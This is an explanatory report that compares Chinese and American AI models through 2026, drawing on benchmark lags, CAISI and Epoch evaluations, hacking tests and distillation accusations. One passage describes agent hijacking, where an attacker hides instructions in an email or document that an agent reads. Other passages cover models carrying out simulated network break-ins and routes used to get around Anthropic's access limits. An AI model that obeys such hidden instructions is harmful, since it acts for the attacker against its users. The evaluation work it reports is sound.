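CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale on which every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's, or about 14 times if 400 points mean tenfold odds, as in chess ratings. Either way, on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time.

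The eight-month figure comes from comparing V4 Pro with older American models. To chart the frontier, CAISI fitted a statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of about two months.

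V4 Pro was tested on nine benchmarks, two of which are held-out, meaning that their tasks are not public. The percentages below are CAISI's. GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap OpenAI model.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
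| PortBench (held-out) | Translating software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
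| Overall score | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The odds implied by these averages differ by less than fourteenfold on every benchmark except OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5's perfect score makes its odds infinite. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, scores of 79% and 46% give an odds ratio of about 4.4. The fourteenfold figure applies to a single task. A benchmark contains many tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, and these shrink the difference between the averages.

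The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field. That assumption is a poor fit for V4 Pro, which beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, but has an overall score 199 points lower.

### Public and held-out tests

GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 3 points on OTIS-AIME, a public mathematics test, and by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. The larger gap on the unpublished test suggests that DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on public tests. A developer can do this deliberately, by training the model on similar questions, or by accident, if web pages in the training data contain the test questions.

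OTIS-AIME and PortBench are poor evidence that V4 Pro was trained for public tests, because they also differ in subject and difficulty. GPT-5.5 got everything right on OTIS-AIME, so that test can't show a bigger lead. SWE-Bench Verified makes a better comparison with PortBench, since both involve software and neither is close to its ceiling. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is held out. But GPT-5.4 mini's score falls from 73% to 41% between the two tests, nearly the same as V4 Pro's fall from 74% to 44%. Unless OpenAI also trained its small model for the public test, the likelier explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply.

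*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it sets score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months from when a closed model first reaches each level to when an open model does. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The results were basically the same for Chinese open models alone. Epoch also reports that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and considers it plausible that their developers work harder at raising public scores.

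Private tests have their own weaknesses, several of which exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run a Chinese model through an outside hosting company instead of its developer, and a badly configured host can make the model perform worse. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. ARC-AGI-2's questions are only "semi-private", because testers must send them to the companies' servers to test closed models. The analysis also relies on judgements about whether some untested model would have reached a level first, and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements under the researchers' direction.

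They suspect that the lag on real work is larger still, because American companies have more business customers and learn from their feedback, but they admit this is a guess. The evidence does indicate that Chinese models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones, and that the true lag is probably nearer to what the private tests show.

### Objections to CAISI's result

Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who follow open models in the newsletter Interconnects, published the most detailed criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026). They trace V4 Pro's low overall score to three benchmarks. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI calculated scores differently from the public ranking.

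CAISI's weighting strengthens this point. It weights the five fields equally and divides each field's weight evenly among its benchmarks. In V4 Pro's evaluation, hacking and abstract puzzles have one benchmark each, and PortBench is one of two in software. Those three of the nine benchmarks therefore carry half the weight, while the three in mathematics carry a fifth. Equal weighting is defensible, but so are other choices, and giving mathematics more weight would have raised V4 Pro's score.

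Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI ran the tests that require a model to act over many steps. CAISI gave every model the same simple program for using a computer and a fixed allowance of text, up to a million tokens on PortBench. Programmers normally use models inside more elaborate tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in them. Brand and Lambert cite Bun, a set of tools for programmers, as a sign that simple setups understate ability. Bun has moved from one programming language to another, a change involving a million lines of code, although benchmark results suggested that AI could not yet do such work. The example shows that the scores may be too low for every model, but the estimated lag would be too long only if V4 Pro lost more than GPT-5.5 did, and the example is not evidence of that.

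The two critics disagree about the conclusion. Brand, who wrote most of the passage, thinks open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than that.

A broader complaint is that CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, has an interest in the outcome. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, included a statement that the department "will ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". A result showing China behind suits that purpose. This is a good reason to check CAISI's work, especially the parts that are not public, but it is not evidence of an error.

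CAISI has two answers, both useful but limited. First, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have dropped the ones V4 Pro did well on. An agency can still favor tests it expects American models to do well on when it chooses in advance, though. Second, CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond is a set of written questions, so matching DeepSeek's score on it is weak evidence that V4 Pro was running at its best in long hacking or programming tasks.

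Epoch's index is a better check because Epoch is independent of the government and uses many public benchmarks. It also places V4 Pro close to GPT-5, less than a point below, and almost exactly level with GPT-5.4 mini. The two groups largely agree on which American models V4 Pro resembles, but they disagree on how to convert that into a lag in months and on whether to judge China by DeepSeek's model or by the best Chinese model available.

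CAISI's cost comparison is easier to fault. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks. Many buyers would want a comparison with a more expensive model, such as Opus 4.6. CAISI's choice is fair if V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are equally capable, as its scores imply. A buyer who trusts DeepSeek's own results would reject that premise and expect V4 Pro to save much more.

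### Which models and which dates

Even with perfect tests, researchers would have to decide what to compare. All three methods compare one country's best model with the other's. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores almost two points higher on Epoch's index. By Epoch's rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released, while V4 Pro was six and a half months behind.

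A country's best model is the right measure of what its most advanced users could do. It is less useful for judging the whole industry, which may have one outstanding company or several good ones. A typical model or a count of leading models would be better for that. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, the United States produced 50 leading models in 2025 and China produced 30.

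A single number also hides large differences between skills, as Lambert (2026) complains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. V4 Pro was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test but 39 points behind in hacking. Kimi K3 also lagged far behind in hacking. TechInformed reports that it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Someone who wants help with algebra should therefore use a different estimate of the lag from someone worried about cyberattacks.

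The published lag is between released models, and Epoch warns that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable ones. If American companies hold back strong models for longer than Chinese companies do, the lag between the best models in existence is longer than the published one. This makes no difference to a customer, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to know which country could first build a dangerous capability. Outsiders have little evidence to answer that question.

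For released models, the choice of date can shift the lag by months. OpenAI announced o3 and its results in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Epoch counts from April, and counting from the announcement would add almost four months to the lag of any Chinese model that matched o3. Release dates depend on technical ability, but also on decisions about safety testing, marketing and available chips. The date a developer finished training would be better for comparing research progress, but companies seldom publish it.

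The amount of computing allowed for each answer also affects the result. Many models can work on a problem for longer, at greater cost, and CAISI's table uses the highest or nearly the highest setting for each. The table therefore shows what the models can do when cost doesn't matter, apart from the limits on text in the longer tasks. A company with a fixed budget would want to know what each model achieves for the same price. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think that American developers use their plentiful chips to push performance as high as possible, while Chinese developers may give up some performance for efficiency. If so, comparing models at maximum effort favours the American approach, while comparing them at equal price favours the Chinese approach.

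The last difficulty is that "America" groups together companies whose models differ in ability. On Arena in March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all ahead of every Chinese company, but Meta's best model had 1,335 points, 129 fewer than ByteDance's. By Arena's formula, Meta's model would have lost about two votes in three against ByteDance's. In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 157.3 points, slightly more than the best models from Meta (155.2), xAI (156.2) and Google (157.1), though the differences are well within the margins of error. The best models from OpenAI (161.7) and Anthropic (162.5) were clearly higher.

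On that date the American lead was the lead of two companies over everyone else, American or Chinese. It was still American in one important sense, since both companies work under American law and Washington can regulate them. But any national explanation of the lead, such as free inquiry or access to capital, also has to account for why Meta and xAI, which share the same institutions and had enormous amounts of money and chips, scored no higher than Moonshot. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, but Moonshot would have had no lag in September if measured against Meta or xAI.

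## How far Chinese models have trailed since 2023

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The 14-month gap probably began with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If so, Chinese developers matched it around May 2024. The four-month gap is probably the one between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which came out a little over four months later.

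Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the months when Chinese companies released nothing better. CAISI and most commentators give the lag on the day a model comes out, when it is shortest. If each new best Chinese model launches five months behind and the next one comes out three months later, the lag grows from five months to eight before dropping back to five, and it averages six and a half. A five-month lag at launch therefore does not show that China has improved much on the seven-month average.

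### A pause in 2025

Chinese models' scores on Epoch's index hardly moved in the second half of 2025. One of Alibaba's Qwen models reached 145.3 points in July, about two points below xAI's Grok 4. New models from Alibaba in September, Moonshot in November and DeepSeek in December scored about the same. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached 150 points with GPT-5 in August and Google reached 154 with Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the gap grew to almost nine points. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December, scored lower than OpenAI's o3, which was seven and a half months older.

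CAISI tested Chinese models twice in these months. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That fairly describes one hacking test, on which GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%. But on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects, V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%.

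In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on one hacking test and the same on the other. It beat GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%. But on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, it scored 56.2%, while Anthropic's Opus 4, more than five months older, scored 66.7%.

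### GLM-5.2: six months behind, or four

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It scored 51 out of 100 on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 44 and Kimi K2.6 at 43. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points more than GLM-5.1, which is the same size, so the improvement did not come from adding parameters.

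CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. At hacking, it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a held-out test of translating software.

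GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models in hacking by only a few months, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, about half of GPT-5.5's 41%. American models' hacking ability had risen so quickly in the spring of 2026 that a model four months behind could have only half the score.

CAISI estimated a lag of six months for GLM-5.2, down from eight for V4 Pro in the spring, but the two Chinese models had similar results, so the drop is weak evidence of a trend. GLM-5.2 led by seven points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles on which CAISI had only estimated V4 Pro's score. On the other benchmarks the two were within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench.

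### Kimi K3: six weeks to eight months

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag in July 2026 ranged from six weeks to eight months. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). The list included 12 tests of vision and 12 of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), but none of hacking, biology or long documents, and no demanding test of pure mathematics. Beating GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the benchmarks Moonshot selected therefore doesn't establish that K3 was the better model overall.

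K3 came third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored between Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, and Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, so scaling01 estimated that it trailed by about a month and a half.

The same blogger also calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3 from Epoch's first test results, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

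The two indexes give different lags because they test different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and K3 was strong at both. The preliminary ECI also used FrontierMath, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Artificial Analysis' shorter lag is more useful to a company that wants a coding assistant, but the ECI's longer lag is a better guide to general ability.

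In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that K3's preliminary score fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. It was not a sudden leap, though Moonshot had made a much larger model than its Chinese rivals. Epoch gave K3 a higher score in September, but the recalculated index had raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by a similar amount, so the increase is no reason to think K3 is better than it first seemed.

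Informed commentators gave somewhat different estimates of the lag. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that K3 had cut it to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. Mowshowitz thought the lag was at least four months and guessed six. He also cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Greenblatt thought Moonshot had made up some of the distance in other ways.

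Hacking was K3's clearest weakness, but even there it was well ahead of GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. In the simulated 32-step break-in, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and K3 reached step 17, still far short of the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. They conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so a real company would be a harder target.

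### October to December 2026

Chinese models were catching up until the autumn, by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, the gap had averaged 10 to 15% over a year before June, when it fell to 6% from 9% in May. China Daily reported that it fell to about 3% in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash.

Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests on 27 October, and the same DeepSeek model did much worse on them. On a new test of independent scientific research, V4.1-Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. On another new test, of real software engineering, V4.1-Flash scored 28%, the best result of any open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. The figures come from *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). DeepSeek uses the name Flash for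 its smaller models, so size may explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that the 3% depended heavily on which tasks the testers chose.

By 8 December, American companies held all of the top ten places on the new index:

| Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 55 |
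| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 54 |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 47 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 47 |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | 42 |

The table leaves out several models, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came fifteenth, one place above GLM-5.4. V4.1-Flash was outside the top 20. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, their makers' second-rank models, both scored higher than every Chinese flagship.

虎嗅网 contrasts the 18-point gap between Fable 5.2 and M4 with a gap of four points in January, when Chinese models held fifth, eighth and ninth place. The comparison exaggerates the change because the index has been revised since January. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the new version, a gain of ten points over GLM-5.3, so the same model that scored 60 before must score about 32 now. The new index gives 60% of the weight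 to tests with unpublished questions or answers, up from 45%, and more than half to four long agent tasks.

A fair comparison has to start on 27 October, when the new index came out. The best American score was then 58 and the best Chinese score 46, a gap of 12 points. Over the next six weeks the American score rose to 65 and the Chinese score to 47, which widened the gap by half, to 18 points.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government institute, reached much the same result. It tested more than 30 models and agents in December and ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. M4 came tenth and was the only Chinese model in the top ten, according to *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. CAICT has no obvious reason to favour American companies, so its result is harder to dismiss as biased for people who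 distrust CAISI because it belongs to the US Commerce Department.

Developers were more optimistic in their own announcements. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim in mid-November that Qwen4-Max had beaten Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. Three weeks later, Qwen4-Max was not in CAICT's top ten for coding. The claim may be accurate for the benchmarks Alibaba chose, but it did not hold up as a general ranking.

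The lag of up to nine months that Ahmed mentioned in late November is a warning about what could happen under tighter limits on chips and distillation. It is compatible with the 3% of October, which was a score gap on a single set of tests. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from the same week, offers some support for the warning. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but people familiar with the matter said the launch could slip into 2027. The company instead released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model.

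### Where Chinese models match and where they trail

The table uses CAISI's evaluations to show how the gap in each field changes over time. For each evaluation, it gives the best publicly available American model's lead over the Chinese model, in percentage points. A minus sign means the Chinese model was ahead.

| Test | V3.1, September 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
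|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 14.3 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics (SMT) | 5.6 | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| Science (GPQA) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 11.9 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| Translating software (PortBench, held-out) | no result | no result | 36.3 |
| Hacking (Cybench, then CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 33.5 | 33.5 | 31.2 |

The middle column makes Kimi K2 Thinking look a little better than it should, because CAISI compared it with the American models from its September evaluation and not with GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, both released that November. The two hacking tests differ, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

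In mathematics the gap almost disappeared within a year. This partly reflects real progress and partly reflects tests too easy to separate the models, since GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both answered nearly everything correctly. CAISI also used Z.ai's own instructions for formatting answers, and the mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without them. CAICT's tests in December confirmed the general picture, placing M4 level with Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. K3's poor result on FrontierMath suggests that a gap remains on problems hard enough to separate the best models.

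Coding results vary by the kind of work. K3 came first in Arena's vote on web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently. At fixing faults in existing programs, American models led by 12 points in both September 2025 and July 2026, although the models on both sides improved by about 20 points in that time. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2.

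Chinese models with the same overall score can have different strengths. M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both have 47 points on Artificial Analysis' index. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro leads by 68% to 56% on a test of command-line work, while M4 leads by 33% to 25% on changes to large codebases.

Chinese models trail furthest on hacking and on long tasks, where a model has to plan, notice its mistakes and continue for hours. The two weaknesses overlap because a simulated break-in is a long task, but UK AISI's figures, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly separate them. On short hacking tasks, open-weight models trailed by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026, before K3. On the 32-step break-in, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old, second-rank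 Anthropic model. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of CAICT, gave China Daily a similar assessment of Chinese models in general, saying they are comparable in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools.

Brand and Lambert's objection to CAISI's simple test program also applies to long tasks in general. CAICT found that changing the program around a model could alter its score on agent tasks by up to 14.5 points, according to IT之家, which is enough to change the models' ranking.

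CAISI also tests resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. In 2025 it found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey such instructions. In 2026 none of the publicly known attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. New attacks that CAISI developed succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against American models, but it still resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's model had. The two models come from different companies, so Z.ai's result does not mean that Chinese developers in general have solved the problem.

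### Unreleased models

American companies have sometimes had models much stronger than any the public could use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations. CAISI included it in the evaluation of GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind the best publicly available model and 36 behind Mythos Preview.

Unreleased models also affect the lag in months. Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The public first got an Anthropic model of similar ability in June, with Fable 5. Measuring the lag from public releases would therefore understate it by three and a half months at this level of ability. This did not affect the lag for K3 in July, because K3 had not reached that level, but it will affect the lag for the first Chinese model that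 does. scaling01 projected from the trends of individual companies that Moonshot or Z.ai would reach it in late December 2026, nearly nine months after Mythos Preview was announced. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave March 2027, or 11 months after the announcement.

Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so an estimate of the gap between the best models in existence would have to subtract the time they hold theirs back. Scaling01 thinks American companies spend about a month longer on safety testing, but this is a guess because outsiders know much less about Chinese companies. Anthropic publishes when its staff first used a model, and American companies let CAISI test versions with the safeguards switched off. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI had to wait for Z.ai to publish the weights and then download them. According to Mowshowitz, Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's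 voluntary 30-day review.

Most of what is known comes from leaks. The Business Times' sources indicated that Z.ai had not finished training GLM-5.5 in late November. If so, Z.ai was not holding back a finished flagship model at that time. There is no comparable information about DeepSeek or ByteDance.

Some of the newest Chinese models are also harder to examine after release because they are proprietary, so testers have to reach them through the company's own service. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists M4 as proprietary, and Artificial Analysis listed GLM-5.3 the same way in August. In the spring of 2026, China's lag behind the United States was nearly the same as the lag of open models behind closed ones, but the two may therefore begin to differ.

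### Whether the lag is shrinking

The answer depends on when the comparison starts:

| Start | End | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 2024 | April 2026 | Lag by Epoch's rule | 14 months to 5 |
| January 2025 | July 2026 | Lag of R1 and Kimi K3 at release | about 4 months to about 5 |
| April 2026 | June 2026 | CAISI's lag for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 8 months to 6 |
| 27 October 2026 | 8 December 2026 | Gap on Artificial Analysis' index | 12 points to 18 |

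The lag seems to have fallen a great deal between 2023 and January 2025 and has since moved up and down, mostly between four and eight months, without a clear trend. China can therefore appear to be catching up if the comparison starts with GPT-4 or V4 Pro, or falling behind if it starts with R1 or in October 2026. R1 is an awkward starting point because DeepSeek had copied one new technique, reasoning, unusually fast. Mowshowitz thinks DeepSeek was about eight months behind in other respects at the time, and if so the lag has shrunk slightly since.

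Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated in China Daily in October that China was two or three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two or three months behind after it. Epoch's figures also show the gap narrowing, but by less. The longest lag it has recorded since 2023 is 14 months, and the shortest is four.

December's 18-point gap may not be a break with the past when converted into months. The best American score had risen by seven points in six weeks, or about five points a month. At that speed, 18 points is a lag of about three and a half months. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models in those six weeks, so the period is a poor guide to the normal speed. If the frontier usually moves half as fast, the lag is about seven months, the same as Epoch's long-run average. Both estimates are rough, but they fall within the range of the previous two years.

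Extrapolating the trends is even less reliable. In July, scaling01 fitted curves to both indexes. The curves for Artificial Analysis' index projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 and that Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February, while those for the ECI projected that Chinese models would never catch up. Three months later, Artificial Analysis replaced the tests that the first projection relied on.

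How far Chinese models trail may depend as much on how often companies release them as on how good each one is. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times. Even if each release were as close to the frontier as before, waiting a year between releases would add three months to the average lag of Moonshot's best model. The national lag would rise by less if other Chinese companies released strong models in the meantime.

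## Whether Chinese progress is copying

Since early 2025 Chinese models have mostly stayed within four to eight months of American ones, although their developers have far less computing power. Some people think this is because Chinese models learned from American ones, an updated version of the saying that China imitates. In September 2026 three American security agencies adopted that explanation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of how they develop models.

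### Four kinds of copying

People use "copying" for at least four different things:

- Using published research. Every developer does this. All the Chinese language models build on the transformer that Google published.
- Following a proven direction. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that training a model to reason at length pays off. OpenAI kept the method secret, so DeepSeek had to find its own for R1, but it knew that the effort was likely to succeed.
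- Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. It is legitimate if the other model's owner allows it, and companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.
- Theft of weights or code. In 2024 American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Stolen weights would be worth more still, because they would give the thief a finished model.

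The accusations against the six companies concern distillation, but news reports often describe it as theft. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Anthropic's Fable. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) describes distillation as one model copying the "inner workings" of another, but a distiller sees only the other model's answers. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House defends open-weight models in general but objects to how Moonshot allegedly made Kimi K3.

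The case for dismissing Chinese progress as copying has four steps:

1. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones.
2. This explains most of what Chinese models can do.
3. A model that learns from another cannot surpass it, so Chinese models cannot pass the frontier.
4. Their results are therefore not real progress.

### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student. The distiller writes many requests that call for a certain skill, such as fixing a program, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It often discards the bad ones. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's replies more probable, by reducing this quantity:

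loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's reply, and p is the probability the student gives that token after reading everything before it. The loss would be zero if the student predicted every token with certainty.

A developer that distils its own model can use more information than an outsider can. If the teacher model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 97% of the time and "Sydney" 2% of the time, its owner can train the student model to match both percentages. An outsider usually sees only the word "Canberra". Companies also tend to hide the reasoning that their models write before answering. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek tried to get around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning behind it. The result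 may be good training material, but it is a reconstruction and may differ from the reasoning that first produced the answer.

A teacher model can also help train a student model without supplying answers to imitate. Anthropic says that Chinese companies used Claude to generate practice tasks for their own models, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers. The student then learns by trial and error, while the teacher sets the tasks or grades the answers.

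Distillation passes on habits that show in the text, such as how to plan a task, when to use a tool and how to check a result, but not the teacher's weights, its design or the engineers' experience of running thousands of chips together. The result also depends heavily on the student, so a company has to build a strong base model before it can benefit from a strong teacher. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, most of which came from R1. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

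### Evidence that Chinese companies distil American models

Anthropic published the most detailed public account in February 2026. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Skills it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and using tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, using tools and computers, interpreting images |
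| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

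An ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model, but would be unlikely to send tens of thousands of variations on one request from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims, because it has not published its server records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the findings to argue for export controls, which it already supported. Even with the records, unauthorised distillation can be hard to identify. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Michigan Public (2026) that separating it from legitimate requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

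There is less evidence about K3 in particular. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for Kratsios's claim. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, mocked the claim. Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which he thought worthy of a Guinness record.

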